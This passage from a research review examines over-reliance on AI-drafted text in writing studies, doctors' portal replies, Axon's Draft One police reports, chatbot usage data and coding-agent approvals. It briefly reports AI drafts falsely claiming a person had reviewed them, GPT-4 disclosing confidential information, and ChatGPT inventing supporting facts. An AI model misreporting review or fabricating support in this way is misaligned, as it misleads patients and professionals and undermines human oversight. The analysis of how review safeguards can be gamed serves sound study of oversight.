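When people read a model's answer and then write in their own words, there may be no accepted text to count. Welzel and Vincent tried to measure the model's influence in this situation. They asked 54 people to read O. Henry's short story "After Twenty Years", then excluded seven who had apparently pasted in text from other AI tools despite instructions not to, which left 47.

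Each person did two tasks, one with a suggestion and one without. One task was to judge whether Bob was wise to wait, and its suggestion was a complete answer that called his decision loyal but misguided. The other was to rewrite the final scene from Jimmy's point of view, and its suggestion was a five-step outline.

Any two texts about the same story will overlap somewhat. Welzel and Vincent therefore also compared the unaided answers with the suggestion, which those writers had never seen, to get a baseline. They used four measures:

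- **Shared words.** This is the number of different words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in either. Mathematicians call it Jaccard similarity.
- **Structure.** The software labels each word by its base form and part of speech, then compares how the two texts use these labelled words.
- **Meaning.** A language model converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software measures how closely the lists point in the same direction.
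- **Sentiment.** The software classifies sentences as positive, negative or neutral and checks how well the two texts match.

| Measure | Full answer: unaided → with suggestion | Outline: unaided → with suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.104 → 0.128 | 0.082 → 0.087 |
| Structure | 0.035 → 0.061 | 0.015 → 0.021 |
| Meaning | 0.670 → 0.707 (not reliable) | 0.615 → 0.643 |
| Sentiment | 0.070 → 0.147 | 0.011 → 0.036 |

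Three of the four measures rose reliably with the full answer, but only sentiment did with the outline. The changes in wording were small. If a response and the suggestion contained 200 distinct words between them, a rise from 0.104 to 0.128 would mean about five more shared words. Welzel and Vincent describe their tests as exploratory because they ran many related tests on a small group.

The full answer may have had more influence because it gave people sentences to borrow, which would fit the earlier finding that people keep much of a finished draft. But people got the full answer only with the analysis task and the outline only with the creative one, so the study can't separate the effect of the form of help from that of the kind of writing. A paragraph also contains more words that could turn up in someone's answer than a five-step outline does.

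Suggestions didn't reliably save time. People spent about 18 minutes on the analysis with the full answer and 15 without it, and about 21 minutes on the scene with the outline and 16 without it. Both differences could be due to chance.

### What overlap misses

Word overlap can be high even when two texts disagree. "The city should charge for parking" and "The city should not charge for parking" share six of seven different words, a score of 0.86. "Drivers ought to pay when they leave their cars downtown" supports the same policy as the first but shares no words with it, so it scores zero. The structure measure doesn't solve this, because it compares words and ignores the order of the argument. The meaning measure is supposed to recognise paraphrases, but its scores were high even for people who hadn't seen the suggestion, because everyone was writing about the same story.

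People's own reports suggest that the overlap scores missed some influence. Of the 47 people, 37 said they had used their suggestion: 22 who had received the outline and 15 who had received the full answer. The outline barely changed the scores, but an outline can determine how a scene unfolds without supplying any of its sentences. Across both groups, 22 mentioned direction and only 10 mentioned wording.

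Of the 47, 28 said that they would have answered differently without the suggestion, but people are often poor judges of what influenced them. Welzel and Vincent don't report how many people called Bob's decision misguided with and without the full answer. That comparison would have been a simpler test of whether the suggestion changed people's conclusions, which matters more than whether they borrowed its vocabulary.

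### A test of live feedback

Welzel and Vincent then built an editor that shows writers these scores as they work. The writer pastes in any AI text they have consulted, and bars at the side show how closely the draft matches it. The editor doesn't block anything. Four university students tried it, thinking aloud as they wrote. Each wrote three paragraphs, choosing their own topic and language model.

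The students noticed the bars and reacted differently. One found it helpful to see a bar jump after pasting in some text. Another had expected a higher structure score and felt reassured. A third tried to push the bars down, and the fourth decided there was room to rely on the model more. So this kind of feedback doesn't always reduce reliance, and Welzel and Vincent don't think it always should, since reusing text is sometimes sensible.

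The test had only four students and no comparison group, so it can't show whether the bars improved anyone's writing or made them think harder. The editor also depends on people pasting in everything they consulted. Because the bars measure similarity, a writer can lower them by replacing the model's words with synonyms while keeping its whole argument, which takes effort but adds none of the writer's own ideas.

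## Drafts written for a doctor or police officer to approve

Over-reliance is easier to identify when a language model drafts a doctor's message or a police report and the professional only has to approve it. A clinic can check the message against the patient's test results, and a court can check the report against video of the arrest.

### Planting wrong suggestions

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

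Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists, the figures were 81% and 25%, and for very experienced ones, 82% and 46%. These gaps overstate the damage from wrong suggestions, because right suggestions probably raised the first figure in each pair. But even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

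Unlike a rating, which is a single choice, a drafted message may contain a dozen claims and some advice. The review mentions a plausible concern that fluent text makes people even more trusting, but it found no study that tested this directly.

Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* describes a simulation that is closer to drafting. Replies that clinicians wrote with a model's draft resembled the draft, while replies they wrote alone differed from both. The researchers interpret this as anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting point. The resemblance alone doesn't prove over-reliance, since a draft may remind a doctor of advice she is glad to include. But the model's errors were mostly misjudgments of the situation or its urgency, and less often false medical facts, so a doctor could confirm every fact in such a draft and still miss that the patient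 needs to go to hospital immediately.

### Drafts in real inboxes

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) analysed logs from a large health system in New York City where a model drafted a reply to every message patients sent through an online portal. Between October 2023 and August 2024, the 75 professionals in the study used the drafts 19.4% of the time.

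This is presumably a share of the messages they answered. If it were a share of all drafts, nearly every reply would have begun from a draft, since 80% of messages received no reply, and the researchers would hardly have called that low use. If it is a share of answered messages, people used about four of every 100 drafts. At eight seconds per draft, it would take a doctor more than three minutes of reading to find each one she used. She could avoid much of this reading by skipping drafts for messages that need no answer, such as a thank-you.

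Use rose from 12% to 20%, particularly among physicians, after the model's instructions were changed. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which people keep more text when more drafts meet their standard. But use may also have risen as people became familiar with the tool, which an observational study can't rule out.

Other clinics had similar experiences. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025. In real-world pilots, clinicians rarely used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. The drafts were usually longer than clinicians' own replies. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. They may have been right, because correcting a draft could be less tiring than writing a reply even if it takes as long.

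*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale et al., 2024) gives examples of how doctors changed the drafts. In one, the model wrote 103 words about a patient's knee, elbow and test results, and the doctor sent 59. In another, the doctor kept the first paragraph and added details about the patient to the second. The 103-word draft ended with a statement that a named person had reviewed and edited the message, although no doctor had read it yet. Sending such a draft unchanged would give the patient a false assurance.

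According to ZME Science, doctors in this study spent more time reading, partly because they had to read the draft as well as the patient's message. A larger analysis led by Dartmouth researchers covered more than 146,000 primary care conversations. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that the drafts often lacked clinical context and could add editing work.

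Doctors edit the drafts often, so it is unlikely that most approve them without looking. But a doctor who shortens a draft and makes it less formal may not have checked the dosage. Usage logs record only clicks and edits, so to learn how many errors reached patients, someone would have to compare the sent messages with the medical records.

Two studies in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* suggest why some errors may be hard to catch. In one, health professionals rated replies from GPT-3.5 as more empathetic and readable than real doctors' replies, but no more accurate, so a pleasant tone is a poor guide to accuracy. In the other, GPT-4 answered messages from teenagers or from people managing their accounts, usually parents, and disclosed confidential information without being asked in fewer than 1% of cases. A doctor checking for such disclosures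 would have to read more than a hundred drafts, on average, to find one, and could easily stop looking.

### What the reply buttons do

In the New York system, clinicians could start with the model's draft, start from scratch or use their usual reply screen, according to NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. The model's text therefore entered the reply only if they chose it, and the patient got no answer if they did nothing.

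Keeping the usual screen also let doctors answer messages as they always had, without deciding whether a draft was good, so some of the low use may be habit. The choice of button is also a poor measure of the draft's influence. A doctor might read the draft and start from scratch but still include its advice, while another might start with the draft and delete nearly all of it.

The New York study looked at only one set of buttons, so it can't show how much their design mattered. A health system could test this by randomly giving half its doctors a reply box that opens with the draft already in it. Those doctors would probably use more drafts, because rejecting one would take an extra step. In the experiment described earlier, hardly any of the people answering constituents' letters deleted a draft once it was in the editor. It would be more important to find out whether the doctors also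 left in more errors.

### How Draft One makes officers read

Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and many police body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that turns a camera's audio into a police report. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the software transcribes the recording, and the officer enters the type of incident and can add details by typing or speaking. The model then writes a narrative of roughly 200 to 800 words, normally in the first person, as though the officer had written it.

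The officer can insert the draft into the report or discard it. The guide advises discarding it if revising would take longer than writing the narrative from scratch. The writer's choice in the earlier table depended on the same comparison, which has the same weakness here because a draft with an unnoticed error looks quick to revise. Discarding the draft also brings up an optional survey asking why, so accepting it is slightly easier.

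Axon built in several safeguards, some of which agencies can switch on or off:

| Safeguard | Setting | What the officer must do | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps marked INSERT where the audio lacked information | Always on | Deal with every gap before submitting | False statements elsewhere |
| Planted absurd sentences | Optional | Remove all of them | Believable errors |
| Minimum change of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words | Optional, and can block the report or only warn | Change, delete or move words | Errors in the rest of the text |
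| No drafts for felonies or arrests | On unless the agency lifts it | Write these reports without Draft One | Errors in reports on other incidents |
| Signed statement | Always on, with wording the agency can change | Type their name to confirm they reviewed the report | Anything they signed without checking |

In one example, the software plants a sentence about an international spy network that turns out to be a group of highly trained squirrels. It adds such sentences only after the officer inserts the draft, and it blocks the report until she removes them. Removing them shows that she looked at the page, but she can spot an absurd sentence by skimming, without checking a single licence plate against the video. A wrong street name would better test whether she checked the facts, but it would do real harm if she missed it.

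The minimum-change setting is even easier to satisfy without checking anything. At 10%, an officer must change 40 words of a 400-word draft, and moved words count as changed, so she could pass by moving two sentences to another paragraph. If she only corrected a car's colour from grey to green, she would have changed one word and would still have to change 39 more. An officer with an accurate draft would have to alter it for no reason. Typing new text into a gap counts toward the total, but removing planted sentences doesn't.

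The signature requirement also has a gap, because in one version of the software officers can copy up to half the draft, 250 characters at a time, before they have to sign.

Draft One also displays the transcript beside the draft, which makes checking quicker. The maze experiments suggest this should help. But if the software transcribed a name incorrectly, the draft will probably contain the same mistake, and the officer would need the recording to discover it. When an administrator creates a new type of user account, its users can't watch the video by default, though they can generate drafts and read transcripts.

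### Which safeguards agencies use

*Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024), a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, quotes Axon's chief executive on the planted errors: "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it." Axon executives also said that agencies were rapidly lifting the limits on using Draft One for felonies and arrests, and that most were using it for all incidents. These remarks are from the product's early days, and Axon did not publish a count.

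In 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, requested records from dozens of agencies, and the records show that practice varies. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, allowed Draft One only for incidents without a criminal charge and required officers to disclose its use. Police in Frederick, Colorado, had turned off the automatic disclosure. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) also describes documents, obtained by the journalist Tekendra Parmar, showing that agencies had switched off the tools that indicate which reports AI had written. These records are good evidence about the agencies they cover, but they don't show how common each setting is or how many agencies require a minimum amount of editing.

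Some agencies add their own steps. A police spokesman in Aurora, Colorado, told Westword that officers typically paste the draft into a Word document, revise it there and transfer it to the records system. This gives them another chance to read the report, but Draft One can't monitor their edits in Word. If Aurora required a minimum amount of editing, officers would have to do it before copying the draft out.

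Agencies have a reason to avoid safeguards, because they buy the software to save officers' time and careful checking uses some of it up. The time saving is also uncertain. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, studied Draft One in Manchester, New Hampshire, where only some officers had access. According to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026), he analysed time stamps showing when officers started and filed their reports. Stanley describes the study as a randomised trial and reports that officers with the software were no faster. They may have typed less but used the time saved to correct the draft, which the time stamps can't show.

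Lifting the limit on felonies is especially worrying because the software has more trouble with some serious cases. The City of Boulder, whose police use Draft One, says drafts can be worse for serious crimes, long interviews and chaotic incidents. The city also describes a test by Axon in which 24 experts scored 120 narratives without knowing which ones Draft One had helped to write. The Draft One narratives scored the same for comprehensiveness, neutrality and objectivity, and better for terminology. But the experts did not score accuracy, and a well-worded report can still be wrong about facts such as who was at the scene.

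### Errors that people noticed

Prosecutors in King County, Washington, told local police in 2024 not to draft reports with AI. In a memo quoted in Route Fifty's *Slow approach to law enforcement AI could combat errors and bias* (2025), they described an "otherwise excellent report" that mentioned an officer who had not been there. The quality of the rest of the report may have made the error harder to spot.

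Techdirt reports that in Heber City, Utah, a draft police report described an officer turning into a frog because the body camera had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. A sergeant said his department learned from this the importance of correcting the drafts. He also said the drafting software saved him six to eight hours a week.

Incident reports show that such errors occur, but not how often officers miss them, because nobody knows how many other errors there were. The reports also overrepresent obvious errors, since a frog is more likely to make the news than a wrong street name, which may stay in a file unnoticed for years. The planted squirrels have the same bias, because they are errors that anyone would notice.

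Officers sometimes notice ordinary errors. Techdirt quotes a Forbes investigation of Form One, a different Axon product that fills in names and addresses on police forms. During a seven-month test in Lafayette, Indiana, officers complained that the tool got names and licence plates wrong even when people stated them clearly on the recording. One wrote that a form he used to complete in 30 seconds now took three minutes. Axon said Lafayette had received early access to the tool. These officers were active reviewers, perhaps because a wrong name in a box is easier to see than a misleading sentence in a narrative.

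### Accurate drafts and the officer's memory

Stanley also objects that even an accurate draft based on body camera footage may change an officer's memory if she reads it before writing down what she remembers. The footage and her memory are separate sources of evidence, so the court would then lose an independent account. Boulder's police list nearly the same effect as a benefit, since a draft can supply details that an officer has forgotten. Whether this helps depends on whether the report is meant to be complete or to record what the officer remembers.

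Stanley also cites the legal scholar Andrew Ferguson, who argues that having to write down the reasons for a stop or search reminds officers of the legal limits on their power. An officer who approves a reason supplied by the software may not get that reminder.

As an alternative, Stanley suggests that officers record a spoken account, which a computer could transcribe and tidy up. Agencies that use Draft One can already let officers generate a draft from narration alone. But Stanley wants agencies to keep the recording of the officer's account, and according to Axon's guide, the system does not store it.

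### Who pays for a mistake

When a doctor or police officer saves time by checking a draft less, the patient or defendant usually suffers most from any error. A patient may follow bad advice, and a defendant may be charged over something that did not happen. The professional takes some of the risk too. The King County memo warned that a false report would be devastating "for the case, the community and the officer."

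A patient often has a better chance than a defendant of catching a mistake before it causes harm. If she asked about her elbow and the reply is about her shoulder, she will notice and can write back, though she probably won't notice if the doctor has underestimated how urgent the problem is. A defendant can dispute a police report, but Stanley points out that in minor cases it is often the only account, besides the defendant's own, that prosecutors and judges see when they decide charges and sentences.

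### Keeping the first draft

A first draft would help a defence lawyer work out which parts of a report came from the officer. In July 2025, EFF argued that Draft One seemed deliberately designed to avoid audits, because it was often impossible to tell the officer's text from the model's. An Axon executive had told prosecutors in a webinar that "we don't store the original draft, and that's by design," explaining that the company did not want to create more disclosure problems for its customers.

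In Ars Technica's *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon replied that an officer must edit, review and approve every report and remains fully responsible for it. The company also said that Draft One follows normal police practice, in which agencies keep only the final report. The comparison is partly fair, since nobody expects officers to save every sentence they cross out, but with Draft One, software writes the first draft instead of the officer. Draft One also requires a signature on every report, but it requires editing only if the draft has gaps or the agency has turned on the relevant settings.

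California's *Penal Code section 13663* became law in October 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires police agencies to keep the first draft of any report written wholly or partly with AI for as long as they keep the report. They must also keep, for the same period, a record of who used the AI and which recordings it drew on. Each report must name the AI program and disclose its use, and the officer must sign to confirm that she reviewed the report and that its facts are true. Under the law, a draft is not an officer's statement, so a lawyer can't treat a difference between the draft and the report as the officer changing her story.

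An analysis for the California Assembly had warned that over-reliance could make officers review reports less critically. The law doesn't require planted errors or a minimum amount of editing, so it does more to help others find over-reliance afterwards than to prevent it. Some agencies have gone further. In December 2025, the San Diego Police Department (2025) barred its members from using any AI program it had not approved.

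Axon responded to the new legal requirements by adding a setting that keeps the model's original text. It is off by default, so agencies elsewhere may still keep no drafts. In medicine, Tai-Seale and colleagues printed drafts beside the replies that doctors sent, so their health system must have kept at least some of both. Researchers have compared many such pairs and found that doctors edit most of the drafts they use. California's police agencies will now have similar pairs, but EFF notes that the state exempts police narratives from public disclosure. Defence lawyers will therefore probably find it easier than researchers to see what officers changed and check it against the video.

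## What usage data and surveys show about everyday reliance

Most people who write with a chatbot have no supervisor or judge reviewing the result, so researchers have to study their conversations or survey them to learn how carefully they work. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) used language models to check 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026 for 11 behaviours that it counts as skilled use, such as clarifying a goal, giving an example or questioning a fact.

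Anthropic found that users iterated in 85.7% of the conversations it sampled, meaning they built on earlier exchanges to refine the work instead of accepting the first response and moving on to a new task. The sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so it left out anyone who asked for a birthday message, copied it and closed the window. If 40% of all conversations ended that way, only about 51% would include iteration.

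Iteration also differs from rewriting. A user who types "make it shorter" six times has iterated, although Claude wrote every word of the result. Another user might copy the first reply into a document and change half of it, and the chat record would show no iteration.

Users who iterated were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who didn't, and four times as likely to point out missing context. Part of this link is automatic, because iterating and questioning both involve writing back after a reply. If each follow-up message had a 5% chance of questioning something, someone who sent two per conversation would question Claude in about 10% of conversations, and an equally critical person who sent ten would do so in about 40%. Anthropic acknowledges that its findings are correlational, so they don't establish that longer conversations make people more careful.

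### More direction, less visible checking

In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced an artifact, Anthropic's term for a document, code, an app or other finished output. Users gave more direction in these conversations but showed fewer signs of checking Claude's work.

| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
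| Giving examples | +13.4 |
| Iterating | +9.7 |
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Questioning the reasoning | −3.1 |

The sample includes 1,209 artifact conversations, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. It is also odd because the earlier result linked iteration with more questioning, and these users iterated more. They may have used their follow-ups to improve the document, for example by asking for a different layout, without checking whether its content was true.

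Anthropic suggests that people may treat work as finished because it looks finished, which would fit the earlier prediction that people check polished text less. But Anthropic also offers two more innocent explanations. Facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a web page, and people may check the result outside the chat. Someone who asks for a budget calculator can enter last month's bills and see whether the total is right, and someone who asks for a report can send it to a colleague. If the result is fine, they have no reason to tell Claude, so the chat record would contain no checking.

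The figures also combine documents with code and apps, so the average could fall just because people building apps checked fewer facts in the chat, even if people who asked for documents were as careful as ever. An experiment could separate the effect of appearance from that of the task by showing the same report to some users as a formatted document and to others as an ordinary chat reply.

### Whose text is ChatGPT working on?

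Many people bring an existing text to ChatGPT instead of asking for a new one. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) examines conversations up to July 2025. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the study used 1.5 million conversations from consumer plans, and software sorted the messages without any researcher reading them.

Writing accounted for about 40% of work-related ChatGPT messages in June 2025. The researchers, quoted in National Review, report that about two-thirds of all writing messages asked ChatGPT to modify text the user had supplied, while the rest asked for new text. Harvard D3, a research institute, concludes that the average professional uses ChatGPT more as an editor than as a ghostwriter.

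The numbers don't fully support that conclusion, because the two-thirds includes translating and summarising. Requests to edit or critique a text made up 10.6% of all messages and writing as a whole 28.1%, so only about 38% of writing messages asked for editing or criticism. Some of those texts may not have been the user's own work, since people also paste in colleagues' reports or letters that a chatbot wrote for them earlier.

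Counting messages also gives more weight to texts that take several requests. Suppose someone has ChatGPT write three letters from scratch, with one request each, and then sends six requests for changes to a fourth letter that she wrote herself. Six of her nine messages, or two-thirds, ask for a modification, but ChatGPT drafted three of the four letters.

Even so, the study shows that people often have the model do the editing. Reynolds and McDonell assumed in 2021 that the model would generate text and a person would edit it. A person can now write the first draft and let the model revise it, which makes revising nearly as quick as generating. She then has to check the revisions, which can be slow. Even a grammar correction can reverse a point, as one did in the student essays described earlier, so a user who accepts every change may end up with an argument she didn't make.

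### Approving a coding agent's work

A coding agent reads files, edits them, and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It may ask permission before each action, and the programmer can usually approve with one key. The software records these decisions, so researchers know more about how people approve an agent's actions in programming than in most other work.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn is the work the agent does after one message, and typically lasts about 45 seconds.

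Programmers who approve fewer steps are therefore not necessarily paying less attention. A programmer who approves every step can stop a bad one by refusing permission, so she seldom needs to interrupt. One who lets the agent run has to watch for trouble and interrupt when she sees it. The most common reason for interrupting was to correct the agent or give it technical information it lacked, which requires some understanding of what it was doing. But some of the increase in interruptions would occur even if people paid no more attention than before, because without permission requests they have to interrupt to stop steps they would once have refused.

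Asking users for frequent approval can also be a poor check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click through out of habit. That may well be true, but a careful reader would also approve 97 of 100 requests if 97 were harmless. The contrast with plans is more informative, because it shows that people do object when they have something substantial to object to. Users also see a plan before the work begins, when changing direction is easy. Similarly, a writer who rejects two outlines before accepting a draft could have more influence over the text than one who presses Tab to accept 40 sentences.

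In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. Software now checks each action and blocks risky ones, so users no longer have to approve every action. Future records of automatic approval will be weaker evidence of trust, because many people will have just kept the default.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, gives a less reassuring picture of experienced users' oversight. In the survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and about half said they carefully reviewed most or all of its code. Yet 61% of the developers who reviewed code carefully often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who gave agents more independence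 also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they didn't use more safeguards to compensate. But the survey didn't measure how often these developers interrupted the agent, so it may have missed some of their supervision.

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to share their records. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the programmer committed (saved to the project's permanent history). In 25%, the programmer wrote all the committed code and used the agent for other things, such as explaining existing code.

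Programmers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 46%, for instance by correcting it or reporting that something didn't work. About 59% of the agent's code made it into a commit. People discarded about 30% and the agent overwrote about 8%, leaving about 3% that people changed by hand. These programmers chose and instructed a lot but rewrote very little. Many of their sessions look passive when measured by who typed the code, even though the programmer may have objected every other turn.

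People kept 65% of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote nearly everything, and 56% in sessions where the person and the agent both contributed. Baumann and colleagues note that this could mean the code was better or that people looked at it less. The volunteers who shared their sessions may also differ from programmers who would rather not.

Programmers can make approving code without reading it less risky by running it afterwards to see whether it works, but writers can't test an essay this way. Programmers still miss some problems, and 51% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

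### When workers say they think critically

Usage records don't show what people were thinking, so for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each person described three occasions when they had used it, which gave 936 usable examples. People said they had thought critically in 59% of them. This often meant checking the output. For example, a nurse checked a pamphlet that ChatGPT had written for newly diagnosed diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines.

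People were less likely to report critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI's ability to do the task. Each extra point on a five-point confidence scale roughly halved the odds. For example, one more point would lower a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking to about 43%. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability raised the odds by about 30%. General trust in AI made no detectable difference once the researchers had accounted for confidence in the particular task.

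The survey measured confidence in AI and critical thinking at the same time, so it can't show whether confidence makes people careless. People may feel confident because the task is easy and needs less thought, or because they have checked the tool many times before and found few mistakes.

People cited trust in the tool as a reason for not thinking critically in 83 of the 319 responses, the triviality of the task in 55 and lack of time in 44. One sales representative had a daily quota and could lose their job for missing it. Another person, who wrote marketing campaigns, left the checking and rewriting to another part of the team. This person's work was passive, but the finished campaign might still be edited thoroughly.

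Some people wanted to improve the AI's output but couldn't. Seventy-two participants described this sort of difficulty to Lee and colleagues. One got negative feedback from coworkers on a document ChatGPT had helped her write, but didn't know how she could have improved it. She could presumably change any word, but she didn't have a better idea of what the text should be.

### Less effort, but more of it spent on judgement

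Lee and colleagues also asked how AI had changed the effort of six mental activities. For each activity, people reported less effort in most examples, from 79% for understanding and organising information to 55% for evaluating it. Evaluation took more effort in about 16% of examples, the highest share of the six, compared with 5% for understanding and organising.

A 2026 study at Iowa State University found that students needed planning and judgement to write with AI. Workers have also said that AI saved them effort, and both findings can be true of the same piece of writing. Suppose a manager writes a reference letter in an hour, spending 10 minutes planning, 40 finding the words and 10 checking. With a language model, she spends 10 minutes planning and giving instructions, 2 waiting for the draft and 13 checking it. The total falls to 25 minutes, so she would truthfully report less effort.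 But planning and checking now take up 23 of those minutes, or 92% of her time, compared with a third before.

Lee and colleagues found that workers spent less effort gathering information and more verifying it, and that they moved from doing tasks to overseeing them. A lawyer said that ChatGPT tended to invent information that supported whatever point he was making, and that checking this took valuable time. In a study by Wu and colleagues, half of the developers both said that agents had reduced their workload and rated at least five of ten supervision activities, such as reviewing unfamiliar code, as very or extremely demanding.

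People also don't always use the judgement a task needs. A student who needs a plan to write a good essay with AI may still skip the plan and hand in a poor one. So the workers' reports of no critical thinking in 41% of examples don't contradict the finding about students. Some of the workers' tasks needed little thought, and in others they may have skipped thinking that would have helped.

The two findings would conflict only if they gave different results for the same quantity, such as the total time similar people spend planning the same kind of text with and without AI. Asking workers whether a task felt easier doesn't measure that time.

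### What people can report about their own effort

People are the best source on how tiring or tedious their work feels, and these feelings can affect what they do next. They can also describe decisions that leave no trace in a document. A keystroke record would show only that a writer accepted AI text unchanged, but as Lee and colleagues point out, she may have thought hard before doing so.

But "less effort" could mean any of four things, according to Lee and colleagues: people thought just as much but had help, they left the thinking to the AI, they thought less overall, or they confused the effort of the task with the effort of thinking critically. The researchers saw signs of this confusion, often when people were happy with the AI's response. The reference-letter writer, who spent three minutes longer checking, and someone who skipped checking altogether would both report less effort.

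People can also misjudge how long their work takes. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which experienced open-source developers believed AI tools had sped them up, although they took 19% longer with the tools. The developers might have been right that the work felt easier. Similarly, people in the earlier experiments who felt in control of their writing could still have underestimated how much the model influenced it.

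The 59% is a share of the examples people described, and the share across all their AI use could be much lower. Lee and colleagues asked each person for one case of creating something, one of finding information and one of getting advice. People probably chose cases they remembered well, and a routine email approved in seconds is easy to forget. Before answering, participants also read examples of critical thinking, such as checking the tone of an email, which helped them understand the question but may also have encouraged them to report it.

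Another problem with surveys about AI is that respondents can now use AI to fill them in. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203. Most of those they removed were incomplete, duplicated or suspiciously fast, and five came from respondents that identified themselves as bots or language models. Another had identical ratings across five sets of questions and a written answer that began "A strong survey response would be:", apparently because the respondent had pasted in a model's output without reading it closely.

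## Interfaces designed to make writers do more of the work

Researchers have tried to get writers to contribute more by changing the text the model produces, the steps a writer must take to get it, when it appears, or how hard it is to edit. They have often measured how much people edited or how they felt about the text, and less often whether the work improved.

### Text that needs finishing

People often keep a fluent draft because they can use it as it stands. In *Ai.llude*, Zhou and Sterman (2024) tried to encourage rewriting by having the model supply text that nobody could use unchanged. In their editor, a writer presses Tab and chooses between suggestions A and B. Suggestion A is an ordinary continuation from GPT-3.5 Turbo that stops at the end of a paragraph or after 60 tokens. For suggestion B, the software separately asks the same model for a plot event, a detail of the setting,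 a harmless background event and a continuation in a joking tone, each in no more than 15 words. It then joins the four answers with ellipses and inserts them.

Zhou and Sterman give an example of each kind of suggestion. Both continue the opening of *Alice in Wonderland*, where Alice sits bored beside her sister on the riverbank. In the fluent continuation, she explores the bank, finds a rabbit hole behind some bushes and decides to follow the white rabbit. The other suggestion contains a creature with a book that can bring pictures to life, half a sentence about Alice resigning herself to the monotony, a squirrel that sits on her lap, and a bank full of wildflowers. A writer could build a scene around the squirrel but would have to connect it to the story herself.

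An early version of suggestion B also had no punctuation or capital letters. Pilot testers found it too hard to read, so Zhou and Sterman made each idea grammatical and left only the connections between ideas rough.

In the study, 27 creative writers, mostly students or recent graduates, each spent about an hour on a short story. They got no suggestions for the first 15 minutes, or until they had written 150 words, and could then request either kind of suggestion as often as they liked.

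| Average per suggestion | Fluent continuation | Four separate ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model's words kept | 60% | 16% |
| Similarity in meaning to the original (1 = the same) | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Editing operations | 444 | 795 |

The first row probably exaggerates the difference in rewriting. If a suggestion contains four equally long ideas and a writer keeps only one, word for word, she keeps 25% of the words. If she did that with 64% of suggestions and deleted the others entirely, she would keep 16% of the words on average without rewriting anything. Several writers described picking out the pieces they wanted and discarding the rest, which is curation. Others said they rewrote the ideas completely in their own words.

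The editing count can overstate how much writers changed the model's words, because it includes every insertion and deletion between the first and last surviving characters of a suggestion. One writer kept most of a continuation about a nervous man arriving at a diner for a blind date, but added a long passage in the middle about his pager and his lifelong nemesis, all of which counted as editing. Sixty tokens are only about 300 characters, so the averages of 444 and 795 operations probably include a lot of new writing. That writing is arguably a better sign of active work than corrections are.

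We can't tell whether the extra editing led to better stories, because nobody rated them and each writer could use both kinds of suggestion in the same story. The evidence on ownership is also weak. Writers who kept less of the model's text, or edited more, tended to feel slightly more ownership, with correlations between 0.1 and 0.3. In a group of 27, a correlation has to be about 0.38 to meet the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Zhou and Sterman call the link inconclusive.

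People may have edited the four ideas more just because the text was worse. They were more likely to say that these suggestions needed rewriting, and some called them messy or irrelevant. Poor suggestions also led to more corrections in Lehmann and colleagues' phone experiment, where people felt less like authors. But some of Zhou and Sterman's writers said they used the four ideas to compare directions for the plot, and sometimes deleted the whole suggestion after getting an idea from it. Bad text alone wouldn't provide that benefit. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing the four ideas with one clumsy passage of the same length.

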